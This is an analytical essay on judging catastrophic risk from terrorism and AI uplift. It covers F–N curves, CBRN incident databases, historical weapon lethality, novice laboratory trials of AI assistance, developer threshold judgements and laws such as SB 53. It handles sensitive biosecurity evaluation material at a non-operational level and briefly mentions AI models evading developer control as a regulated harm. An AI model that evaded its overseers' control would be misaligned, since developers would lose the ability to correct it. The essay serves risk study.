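Safety engineers face a similar problem with chemical plants, dams and railways. They often draw an F–N curve rather than reduce the risk to an average. The curve shows how many times a year accidents kill N or more people, for every value of N. The *ALARP Demonstration Guidance Document*, from Ireland's Commission for Energy Regulation, defines F as this cumulative frequency. Frequent small accidents appear at the left of the curve and rare disasters at the right. The curve is close to the one Kaplan and Garrick proposed, but it uses yearly frequencies instead of probabilities.

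Regulators can then draw a limit line that the curve must stay below. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, gives the usual form:

F ≤ C / N^k

C sets the height of the line and k its steepness. When k is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, and engineers call the line risk neutral. When k is 2, it must be a hundred times rarer, and they call the line risk averse. On the logarithmic axes of an F–N chart, a power law with exponent *a* is a straight line with steepness a − 1, so the risk-neutral line is as steep as a power law with an exponent of 2. At that steepness, each tenfold range of tolls contributes equally to expected deaths.

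The choice of *k* can reverse a ranking. In the earlier invented example, one method has 1,000 attacks a year that kill about one person each, and the other has an attack every ten years that kills 100,000 people with probability *p*. A neutral line drawn through the common method's 1,000 deadly attacks a year allows 100,000 deaths once a century. The rare method is on that line if *p* is 1 in 10, and at a tenth of the allowed frequency if *p* is 1 in 100. A risk-averse line through the same starting point allows 100,000 deaths once in ten million years. If *p* is 1 in 100, the rare method exceeds that limit by a factor of 10,000.

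So k measures how much extra weight large disasters deserve. TU Delft explains the steeper line by public aversion to accidents with many deaths. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also says in *COMAH Safety Reports* that decisions about whether a safety measure costs too much should take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that limit lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. For example, a neutral line with C at 0.01 allows 100 deaths once in 10,000 years. A plant whose only possible accident kills 100 people once in 5,000 years fails the test, with 0.02 expected deaths a year, but a plant that follows the line all the way up to 1,000 deaths passes, with about 0.075 expected deaths a year. The safer plant fails because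 part of its curve is above the line, and the test ignores how far below the line the rest is.

Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected disutility, the average harm from accidents. An analyst can still count a disaster with 1,000 deaths as more than 1,000 times as bad as a single death, but has to say how much worse and apply the same weights to the whole curve. Either approach requires an estimate of how often the largest tolls occur. Engineers can often estimate this from the failure rates of valves, tanks and alarms, but there are no comparable rates for people trying to cause a disaster.

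## How often do attackers come near what their method allows?

Some attempts to cause a disaster are on record, though there may be no failure rates for them. Most attacks fall far short of the death toll their method allows, for three obvious reasons. The attacker may not want the largest possible toll, may prefer a method that works reliably, or may aim for a huge toll and fail. The death count alone doesn't show which reason applies, but the difference matters a lot once attackers can get better help. Extra skill might greatly help someone who tried to carry out a massacre and failed, but it does little for someone who never wanted one.

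### What attackers want

In November 1975 Brian Jenkins, an analyst at RAND, testified before a committee of the California State Assembly on whether terrorists would ever use nuclear weapons (*Will terrorists go nuclear?*, 1975). His answer, quoted in Miller's *Catastrophe Update*, was that terrorists "want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". He reasoned in *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue* (1976) that mass casualties don't serve terrorists' goals and could turn the population against them. If he was right, a group that could kill thousands would usually choose not to.

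In *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism* (1977), Jenkins allowed that new kinds of adversaries might appear who were more likely to turn to nuclear terrorism. But the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that he still thought mass killing would not serve most groups. Almost 20 years after his original remark, Bruce Hoffman, who had also worked at RAND, challenged it. Jenkins later revised it, accepting that some terrorists want many people dead as well as many watching.

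That didn't lead Jenkins to expect nuclear terrorism. He told Government Executive in *Expert says nuclear terrorism is not a major threat* (2008) that there was "no logical progression from truck bombs to nuclear bombs". Later, in *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat*, he called the threat overblown, and Lauder took the opposite side. Jenkins's two positions are consistent, since a group can want mass death without having the means to cause it.

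About half of all terrorist attacks since 1970 killed nobody. That fits Jenkins's original view, but it would also fit if many attackers tried to kill and failed. Stronger evidence for his view is that even very violent groups depend on supporters. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the Islamic State wouldn't want to harm large numbers of its own people. A disease that spreads from person to person could easily do that.

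Byman and Subrahmanian worry more about cults and nihilistic individuals, who have no supporters to lose. The FBI now has a category for people who want society to collapse and commit crimes to bring that about. There are probably few such people, but a method's worst-case death toll matters most in their case, because their aims give them no reason to stop short of it.

### Methods that work

Attackers who do want many deaths still have to choose a method, and CSIS argues that most terrorist groups choose conservatively. A new type of bomb that fails to explode wastes money, embarrasses the group and can expose its members to the police. The more a group experiments, the more chances informers have to notice. The old methods also work well enough. Guns and bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Even the attackers of 11 September 2001 combined two established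 methods, hijacking and suicide attack.

This caution can make sense even for a group that only cares about the death toll. Suppose one method kills ten people in nine attempts out of ten, and another kills 1,000 people once in 200 attempts. The reliable method kills nine people per attempt on average, and the ambitious one kills five. But if help raised the ambitious method's chance of success from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100, its average would rise to ten, more than the reliable method's. A group's preference for reliable methods could therefore disappear if the alternatives became more reliable.

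Olvera interviewed people with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* and reports that they consider biological weapons both hard to make and bad as weapons. An attacker can't time or aim a virus, and can't easily protect their own side without giving the plan away. For nearly any practical goal, a gun or a bomb is cheaper and more predictable. This argument is convincing for groups with political goals but much less so for someone who wants indiscriminate death, because that person has no need to aim the weapon.

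Groups can also learn. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, describe how the Islamic State made its vehicle bombs deadlier through trial and error, and how the bombs declined in quality towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, when many of its skilled engineers were dead. They treat early failures with a technology as a normal stage of adopting it. But a small cell planning one attack has far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes than the Islamic State, which could practise constantly during a war.

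### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted mass death and was willing to try unfamiliar methods. It had tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars and its own scientists. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive by any non-state group to date, but a failure. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*, the cult tried to attack people with a toxin in 1990 and with anthrax in 1993. Nobody noticed the first attempt, and the second killed some pets and birds but injured no people.

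Its chemical attacks did kill people. A sarin attack in Matsumoto in June 1994 killed seven, although the three judges it targeted survived. The attack on the Tokyo subway the following March killed 13, by the police count. The two attacks killed 20 people in total, although the group had more money and scientific talent than almost any other terrorists have had.

The Tokyo attack looks much worse when the injured are counted. In *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020*, explosives are 18 times as common as chemical weapons, but the three attacks with the most dead and injured were chemical. The attack with the most deaths was in Urumqi, China, in 2009, where 184 people were killed.

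Aum's record could mean either that mass killing with these weapons is too hard even for a rich group with scientists, or that Aum was unusually badly suited to it. *Aum Shinrikyo’s Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes the cult's difficulties to unchecked fantasies, self-imposed ideological limits, and capricious leaders. A calmer group with the same resources might have done better. With only one group of this kind on record, we can't tell how much of the failure came from the difficulty of the task and how much from the cult itself.

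Other groups did no better. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) says al-Qaeda's effort to obtain anthrax in Afghanistan was only mildly serious and produced no results. Al-Qaeda's affiliate in Iraq set off bombs containing chlorine in 2006 and 2007. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the bombers, said the blasts killed people but the chlorine didn't. The Islamic State later had some 30,000 fighters and controlled a population larger than New York City's, but its chemical weapons were still crude.

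The review treats the anthrax letters of 2001 as the one outstanding exception of the previous 25 years. The letters killed five people in the United States, and Olvera counts them as the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who researched biological weapons for the US government and had access to secure laboratories, acted alone in sending them. If the FBI is right, the attacker already had the expertise that Aum and al-Qaeda lacked.

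The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, but the attacker might have been able to kill many more. He sent the letters to selected journalists and members of Congress, which isn't what someone would do to kill as many people as possible, so the toll may reflect what he wanted. A gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016, about ten times as many as the letters did. That difference doesn't show that expertise in biology adds little to an attacker's power, because we don't know the highest toll the sender of the letters could have caused.

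### What the incident databases show

Famous cases are a poor sample, so researchers at START have tried to list every known attempt by non-state actors to use CBRN weapons. Binder and Ackerman (2019), in *Pick Your POICN*, introduced a database of 517 events from 1990 to 2017, including plots that never became attacks. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal*, describes its successor, which runs to 2024:

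| Stage reached | Events | Share of all events |
|---|---|---|
| Any recorded event | 593 | 100% |
| Attack or attempted attack | 284 | 48% |
| Known or apparent CBRN injuries | 159 | 27% |
| Known CBRN deaths | 65 | 11% |

The 65 deadly attacks are 23% of the 284 attacks and attempts. Binder gives 31.3%, which doesn't match his own counts. The death toll is unknown for another 28, so the true share could be higher.

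These attacks killed at least 546 people over the period, about a tenth as many as terrorists killed by all methods in 2025. They averaged 8.4 deaths per deadly attack and 1.9 per attack overall, which is close to the average for terrorism in general. Other totals from the same database are higher, with 980 deaths between 1990 and 2020, possibly because they include people who died from explosives in attacks that also used chemicals. On either count, these attacks have killed no more than a few people each on average.

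Most of the attacks used chemicals. Only 28 involved a biological agent, and every biological attack or attempt since 2011 has used a toxin, which can't spread between people. The nuclear events were all attempts to acquire material. Binder also found that 122 of the 284 attacks took place in or near an active insurgency, and he thinks researchers have wrongly grouped insurgents with terrorists. Insurgents often have more money and a safer place to work than terrorists do, so they may be more likely to improve.

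The database can't show how often attempts at mass murder fail, because many of the attackers had no such aim. All 22 of the anti-abortion events were actual attacks, for instance, and one of the most common chemicals in the data is known mainly for its stench. Counting such attacks as failures would make mass killing look harder than it is. On the other hand, the researchers used only public sources, so they presumably missed plots that the plotters quietly abandoned. Binder suggests that abandoned and failed plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do.

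### Deadlier weapons, safer battlefields

Armies usually do want to hurt the enemy, and they have had centuries of practice. If deadlier weapons always led to more casualties, it should show up in war. In 1964 a group led by Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel, studied this for the army. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964) proposed scoring each weapon by multiplying several factors:

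theoretical lethality index = rate of fire × targets per strike × incapacitating effect × range × accuracy × reliability

Tanks and other mobile weapons get extra factors. In *Handbook on Ground Forces Attrition in Modern Warfare*, Dupuy, Brinkerhoff and colleagues (1986) define the result as the potential casualties per hour if people stood evenly spaced, one per square metre, so it is a kind of method ceiling for a fixed number and spacing of targets.

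| Weapon | Index |
|---|---|
| Hand-to-hand weapons | 23 |
| Longbow | 36 |
| 17th-century musket | 19 |
| Mid-19th-century rifle | 102 |
| First World War machine gun | 3,463 |
| Second World War fighter-bomber | 1,245,789 |
| One-megaton nuclear airburst | 695,385,000 |

The last figure is about 30 million times the first. Yet the share of soldiers killed or wounded on a day of battle fell. Around 1630 the winning side typically lost about 15% of its men in a day and the losing side 30%. An American division in combat lost about 13% a day in the Civil War, 4% in the First World War and 1.2% in the Second.

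Dupuy and colleagues think the main reason is that armies spread out. They added up the index values of all the weapons in a typical army of 100,000 and divided the total by the area the army covered:

| Period | Area (km²) | Total index (millions) | Index per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antiquity | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Napoleonic Wars | 20 | 5.5 | 0.27 |
| American Civil War | 26 | 14.3 | 0.55 |
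| First World War | 250 | 233 | 0.94 |
| Second World War | 2,750 | 1,281 | 0.47 |
| 1973 Arab–Israeli War | 3,500 | 1,650 | 0.47 |

Between antiquity and 1973, an army's total lethality rose 825-fold, but the area it covered rose 3,500-fold, so its killing power per square metre fell. This is probably the clearest case of the potential death toll rising without a matching rise in actual deaths.

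It has important limits. The decline is in daily rates, and battles used to last about a day with weeks between them, whereas in the First World War they hardly stopped. The annual casualty rate for American troops was 24% in the Civil War and 53% in 1918. These figures exclude civilians, and deaths can rise even as the percentage falls if armies are growing. The 1964 report also calls its calculations on dispersion "relatively crude and tentative".

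Armies didn't adapt immediately, either. A new type of rifle bullet in the mid-19th century raised the infantry's effective range from under 200 metres to over 1,000, and casualty rates doubled. The handbook rates the bullet's effect on casualties above that of the machine gun, tank or fighter-bomber, although those weapons score far higher on the index. The 1964 study found that armies usually took about 20 years to go from first adopting a weapon to using it fully, and casualties can be very high during that period.

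Dupuy's explanation also differs from the three reasons why terrorists fall short. The soldiers wanted to hit the enemy, had weapons that worked, and often succeeded, but their targets spread out. Civilians can't do that without giving up trains, concerts and cities. A crowded station can hold one person per square metre, a density that would be absurd to assume on a modern battlefield, so Dupuy's finding gives little reason to expect that spreading out would protect civilians. They would need other defences, such as vaccines or better policing, which also take time.

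### Would better help have changed the outcome?

Past failures may be a poor guide to future attacks if attackers failed because they lacked skills that AI can supply. Binder finds that violent non-state actors generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. Terrorists are often educated enough to use AI's help. Everyone who masterminded the five major jihadist attacks in one study, from the 1993 World Trade Center bombing to the 2005 London bombings, had a university degree. Former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram have told the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich that they used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, though not for CBRN weapons.

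An attack needs someone who is willing and able. Olvera asked two experts to estimate how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes, and their answers ranged from under a hundred to tens of thousands. If the high estimate is right, motive is probably the main limit, because thousands of people could do serious harm and choose not to, but skill could well be the main limit if the low one is right.

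Suppose one person in a million would kill on a huge scale if they could. Among 20,000 capable people, we would expect 0.02 such killers, so probably none. If help from AI made ten million people capable, we would expect ten. This assumes that skill and murderous intent are unrelated, which may be wrong, and a chatbot cannot provide ten million people with laboratories. But the example shows how a long record without a catastrophe could end even if nobody's aims changed.

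One success could also kill more people than all the failures combined. None of the 284 attacks in Binder's data killed thousands of people. If each had the same chance of killing 10,000, that record would be consistent with any chance up to about 1%. At 1%, the expected toll would be 100 deaths per attack, roughly 50 times the recorded average. Few of the 284 were serious attempts at mass murder. If only ten were, the record would be consistent with a chance of success as high as about 26%.

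The first reason to doubt this case is the history of similar warnings. After 2001, political leaders feared that terrorists would get weapons of mass destruction, and that fear helped to justify the invasion of Iraq. Later they warned of devastating cyberattacks by terrorists. As of May 2026, nobody could confidently attribute a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Attackers in those years more often used knives and vehicles. Terrorists have often quickly adopted new ways of communicating, but they have mostly killed with whatever was cheap and easy to get.

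Written advice may not supply the missing practical laboratory skill either, because that skill comes from experience. CSIS adds that attackers also need materials, money and an organisation that can keep a secret. Aum failed even though it had most of these.

Olvera argues that AI also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so it may not change which method an attacker prefers. But equal help with every method could still make the more ambitious ones more attractive, because a method that works once in 200 attempts has far more room to become reliable than one that already works nine times in ten.

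Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI makes the worst cases more severe but the likelier ones only moderately more severe. CSIS similarly expects low-level attackers to become modestly more competent and doesn't expect a wave of sophisticated attacks. Byman and Subrahmanian still think that a small probability of catastrophe justifies "sustained vigilance", but they don't estimate that probability.

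## Has AI raised the ceiling, or helped more people reach it?

AI could make an unskilled attacker somewhat more competent, or help an expert build something worse than any existing weapon. In 2023 Sandbrink expected language models mainly to do the first and biological design tools the second. He expected language models to supply knowledge that earlier weapons programmes had lacked, and to help more as they became laboratory assistants. He thought design tools might let sophisticated users create diseases much worse than any seen so far.

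Biosecurity researchers say AI "raises the floor" when it lifts many people's actor ceilings, and "raises the ceiling" when it lifts the method ceiling.

Raising the ceiling and helping more people reach it can add the same amount to expected harm. In the earlier invented example, attacks with the rare method became ten times as frequent, which raised expected deaths from 100 to 1,000 a year, with an attack that kills 100,000 people about once a century. If the ceiling rose tenfold instead, expected deaths would also reach 1,000 a year, but from an attack that kills a million people about once in a thousand years. A trial with ordinary volunteers might detect that more people can reach the existing ceiling, but it could hardly detect a higher one.

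### Agents that run the specialist tools

By 2026, a single AI system could do both of the things that Sandbrink expected from separate ones, so it was harder to tell from a system's type which risk to worry about. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Righetti, Lukosiute and Black point out that language models can now act as agents that write code and complete long, multi-step tasks, and there is evidence that they can operate biological design tools. A novice who couldn't run such a tool may be able to have an agent run it. An expert can use the same agent to generate and test far more designs than before.

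The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced AI models, came to much the same view three months later. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) keeps the two categories of risk but puts agents in both. It stresses that an agent can lower barriers without advancing biology, simply by reducing the expertise people need to use what already exists. It also warns that an agent and a design tool together may have abilities that don't show up when developers test either one alone.

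These are mostly warnings about what could happen. The brief calls its concerns preliminary and qualifies nearly all of them with "may". Its strongest evidence on agents is a June 2026 RAND assessment in which agents could already carry out initial steps in choosing and operating several biological tools. Righetti and colleagues add that nobody knows whether some harmful capabilities would require new data on dangerous pathogens. If new data is needed, faster coding would help much less.

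The blurring is also limited to which system has which effect. The difference between an actor ceiling and a method ceiling is as clear as before. Sandbrink had expected some of the blurring, since he thought the two kinds of AI would converge and might then both raise the worst outcome and make it widely accessible.

Speed is hard to classify for the same reason that one driver controlling a fleet of cars is. If an AI agent lets an expert test in a week what would otherwise take a year, the expert's own ceiling rises. But a state laboratory could already have assigned a hundred people to the same work, so the method's ceiling may not have risen.

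### Novices in a real laboratory

There is better evidence on novices than on experts, because researchers can put novices in a laboratory and see how far they get. Language models already help novices a great deal with biology tasks done at a computer, but an attacker would also need to work with real materials.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind at the time. The organisers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates and half from biological fields. Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The organisers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training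 in using language models.

The participants worked on five tasks that together modelled how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions or help from other people. Assessors didn't know which group had produced a sample. The developers' safety classifiers, which block risky requests, were off, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the results.

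The main measure, which Hong's team chose in advance, was the share of people who completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

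The last column is U, the measure of uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues proposed. The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but the difference was one person and means very little. No task showed a significant difference among all participants either, although the AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five.

The cell-growing task comes closest to showing a benefit. People with AI finished it about six days sooner on average, and among those who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in success was statistically significant. The significant difference warrants some caution because it came from a test only for a benefit from AI, which makes significance easier to reach, and was one of several comparisons.

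Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. The steps aren't independent, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a small early lead will show up again at later steps. A statistical model of how far people progressed gave an 81–96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped. People with AI were also more likely to start a task, which could matter for someone who would otherwise have given up at the beginning.

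### What the trial could have missed

Only nine people completed the central tasks, so the trial couldn't estimate AI's effect on them precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting novices' success by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

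The organisers hadn't expected so few successes. They planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Specialists and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. In both sets of figures, AI more than doubles the success rate. The organisers and the people surveyed therefore overestimated how well novices would do, and probably how much AI would help them.

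Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one model to get more out of the data, an analysis they hadn't planned at the start. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that it helped at all is about 86%. For the three central tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

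The upper ends of these ranges are probably more useful than the estimates themselves. They make it unlikely that mid-2025 models tripled the success of typical novices on typical tasks. If the number of people able to use the rare method rose by a factor of 1.32, the central estimate, and attacks rose in proportion, expected deaths would go from 100 to 132 a year. That would be a real increase, but much smaller than the tenfold one considered above.

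Small gains might still compound over a long project. If an attack needed five independent steps and AI made each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack would be more than five times as likely to succeed. The trial found no sign of such compounding across its three central tasks, but was too small to rule it out.

An earlier pilot had the opposite problem. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States with no experience of this kind of work tried a common laboratory procedure. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Three people with AI and one without it finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three.

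If AI made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least that large in its favour would occur about one time in four. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so these success rates overstate how often people working alone would succeed. Most of the internet group eventually completed the task, which left little room for AI to improve on their results. In the larger trial, the task was so hard that nearly everyone failed with or without AI, so there were few successes to compare.

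The Los Alamos researchers concluded that such studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance, and should instead record in detail where AI helps people and where it fails them. Their own notes include a useful example. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which volunteers used while the team was designing the study, often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. But a company or a government can't learn the size of the effect from notes like these, and needs bigger trials for that.

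### Which barriers are left?

Much of the practical skill that untrained people lack is tacit knowledge, which people normally learn by watching others and practising. RAND argued in December 2025 that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than people have assumed.

One result from the larger trial supports RAND's view. The organisers expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. So part of the barrier was already gone before language models arrived, which leaves less for AI to add.

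AI was less useful in the DNA task, which needed exact technical answers that the models often got wrong. Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the others, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones. They became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

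Some of this may be due to how people used the models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, and some barely used the models. But heavier users did not clearly do better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

The age of the models matters more. ChatGPT o1 dates from late 2024. Participants in the larger trial mostly had models from the first half of 2025, with GPT-5 available for the final two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the final few days. Neither study covers a model from 2026, or the agents that GovAI and the Frontier Model Forum are worried about. Newer models could also fix the problem of wrong technical answers fairly quickly, and Hong and colleagues say that specialised biology systems released since then make significantly fewer such errors. Their finding that AI gives novices a modest benefit may already be out of date.

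The trial measured what chatbots did for beginners in 2025, so it isn't a reply to the warnings about what agents may do next. Luca Righetti worked on both the trial and the GovAI post, and the Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial.

### Experts and new weapons

For new weapons, outsiders have to rely largely on developers' conclusions from their own tests, because publishing the details could be dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. The lower one concerns known kinds of weapon and people with basic technical training. The higher one concerns new kinds of weapon, and whether a model can replace the rare specialists, since the need for their skills is now the main obstacle to developing such weapons.

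Anthropic has treated all its recent top models as having reached the lower threshold, including Claude Opus 5.5 in the *System Card* published with it in September 2026.

That may seem to contradict the trial with novices, in which AI made no significant difference. One reason for the difference is that Opus 5.5 is more than a year newer than most of the models in the trial. Another is that a trial starts from the assumption that AI makes no difference and looks for evidence against it, whereas Anthropic starts from the possibility of serious help and adds protections unless it can rule that out. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the lower threshold, and that it has classified its models "conservatively". These classifications are precautions, so they shouldn't be quoted as measurements of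 how much AI helps.

In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 hadn't crossed the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers even though it was below the threshold.

Mythos 5.1, released in September, was modestly more capable overall. Anthropic again decided that it fell short, explaining that the model was weak at coming up with new ideas, had poor strategic judgement, and tended to make mistakes that only an expert would notice. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1.

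The last of these weaknesses affects novices most. An expert can discard bad suggestions and use the good ones, while a novice may spend weeks following a bad one. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason language models help novices so little despite scoring so well on biology tests. If they are right, a model could help experts much more than novices, and a trial with novices would understate its value to experts, who have the highest ceilings.

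A model crosses Anthropic's higher threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists. A team that recruited such a specialist could already do this work, so a model could cross the threshold by making top-level expertise easier to get, without raising the ceiling beyond what the best people can do. In practice, wider access may be hard to separate from a higher ceiling, because having more teams working at that level would make it more likely that one of them finds something new.

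In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the decision but has doubts about how the company reached it. Each new model does a little better than the last, and Anthropic then decides whether the improvement is enough to cross the threshold. He wants the company to state what result would have been enough. He worries more that someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and that their abilities will then jump. He isn't convinced that the present tests would "catch that day in advance".

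This is a serious objection, because the case that these models fall short depends on their weaknesses. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, also points out that the verdict depends heavily on exercises run with people, which show what particular users got out of a model in a limited time. Nobody knows whether the model's poor judgement is more likely to disappear gradually over several releases, which the tests would probably pick up, or to stop mattering suddenly, for instance if users learned to pair the model with a tool or a person that supplied the judgement.

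One public report suggests that skilled people are among those who need watching. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that "could support" such development. Work that "could support" a weapon is still far from producing one, and much legitimate research would fit that description, so the wording doesn't establish that the scientists meant any harm.

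### Attackers who asked a chatbot

The known cases of violence in which the attacker had used a chatbot are very different. On 1 January 2025, a serving US special forces soldier blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself, and seven other people had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT for information about explosives. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said the answers contained only publicly available information and came with warnings.

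The police established that he consulted a chatbot, but not that it made the attack possible or any worse. To prove uplift, someone would have to show that he couldn't have done as well with a search engine. His military background makes it less likely that he needed the chatbot, though it may still have saved him time.

In February 2026, an attacker in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada, shot and killed eight people, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account the previous June because of violent content, but hadn't told the police at the time. The ban doesn't show that ChatGPT taught the attacker anything, and a shooting of this kind requires little technical knowledge. The more pressing question in this case may be when a company should report a user, which is separate from whether AI has raised the ceiling.

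The attacks in Las Vegas and Tumbler Ridge killed far fewer people than the worst attacks carried out with the same methods without AI, such as the Nairobi bombing and the Christchurch shootings. Even those tolls are tiny compared with what researchers fear from a new disease. If a chatbot contributed to either attack, it helped somebody use a familiar method, and the death toll stayed well below that method's ceiling. The same goes for the former Boko Haram members who said they had used AI to plan attacks.

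Two cases are too few to show what AI help with violence usually looks like. Investigators also find chat logs mainly when they have an attacker's devices and a reason to search them, so chatbots may have played an undetected part in other attacks.

### Average novices and unusual ones

The people who matter most in a trial of uplift may be the least typical participants. Suppose AI gave one novice in a thousand an ability they would never otherwise have had, and did nothing for anyone else. Among a million novices, a thousand would gain it. But a group of 77 would have only about a 7% chance of including even one of them, and if it did, the one extra success would look like chance.

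The nine people who completed the central tasks are probably a better guide to a capable attacker than the other 144. Four of them had AI and five didn't, and groups that small are far too small to show whether AI matters more or less for unusually talented people than for others.

Participants also worked under conditions that were in some ways easier than an attacker's and in other ways harder. The organisers gave them a fully equipped laboratory and everything else they needed, all of which an attacker would have to obtain in secret. They never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But they couldn't study at home or work with a partner, and they had only eight weeks, whereas a determined attacker might take a year.

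The upper limit of 2.6 applies to how much more likely a typical novice was to complete a typical task with help from mid-2025 models. It helps to estimate how many more people might become capable of a first step, and so perhaps how much more often attempts would occur. None of the results is about deaths, and the 2.6 figure doesn't limit the toll of a successful attempt, which would depend on the weapon and on how well others responded. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from the most advanced models.

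## Should AI uplift be judged by the worst outcome it allows?

AI companies and lawmakers have already had to decide which harms justify the strictest safeguards. Most start with how bad an event could be, but they disagree about how bad it has to be and how much its probability matters.

### What current rules count as severe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar requirements from January 2027. The legislature originally set the act's threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, but later amendments lowered it to 50, to match California's. In Europe, companies can sign a 2025 code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

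The companies also have their own policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers the risks the company considers most serious, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with the Californian and European rules. Anthropic's equivalent is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Google's is the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also governs Google DeepMind's models.

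| Text | Harm it covers | Role of probability |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident | The risk must be "foreseeable and material" |
| EU code of practice | No casualty number | Signatories estimate it alongside severity |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not part of the definition |
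| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, in one incident | OpenAI estimates it alongside severity |
| Anthropic | No casualty number; for new weapons, consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse | Users must not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophe |
| Google | No casualty number; "severe scale" | Part of the threshold, which refers to "expected harm" |

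California's law has a fairly low threshold of 50, but it covers only certain kinds of incident. An incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. If a chatbot helped someone plan a conventional bombing that killed 168 people, the case wouldn't count because the weapon isn't on the list, even though the toll would be more than three times the threshold. The law therefore excludes nearly every kind of attack that terrorists carry out.

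The words "single incident" exclude harm spread across many attacks. Help that added two deaths to each of 1,000 attacks would cause 2,000 deaths without any one attack killing close to 50 people.

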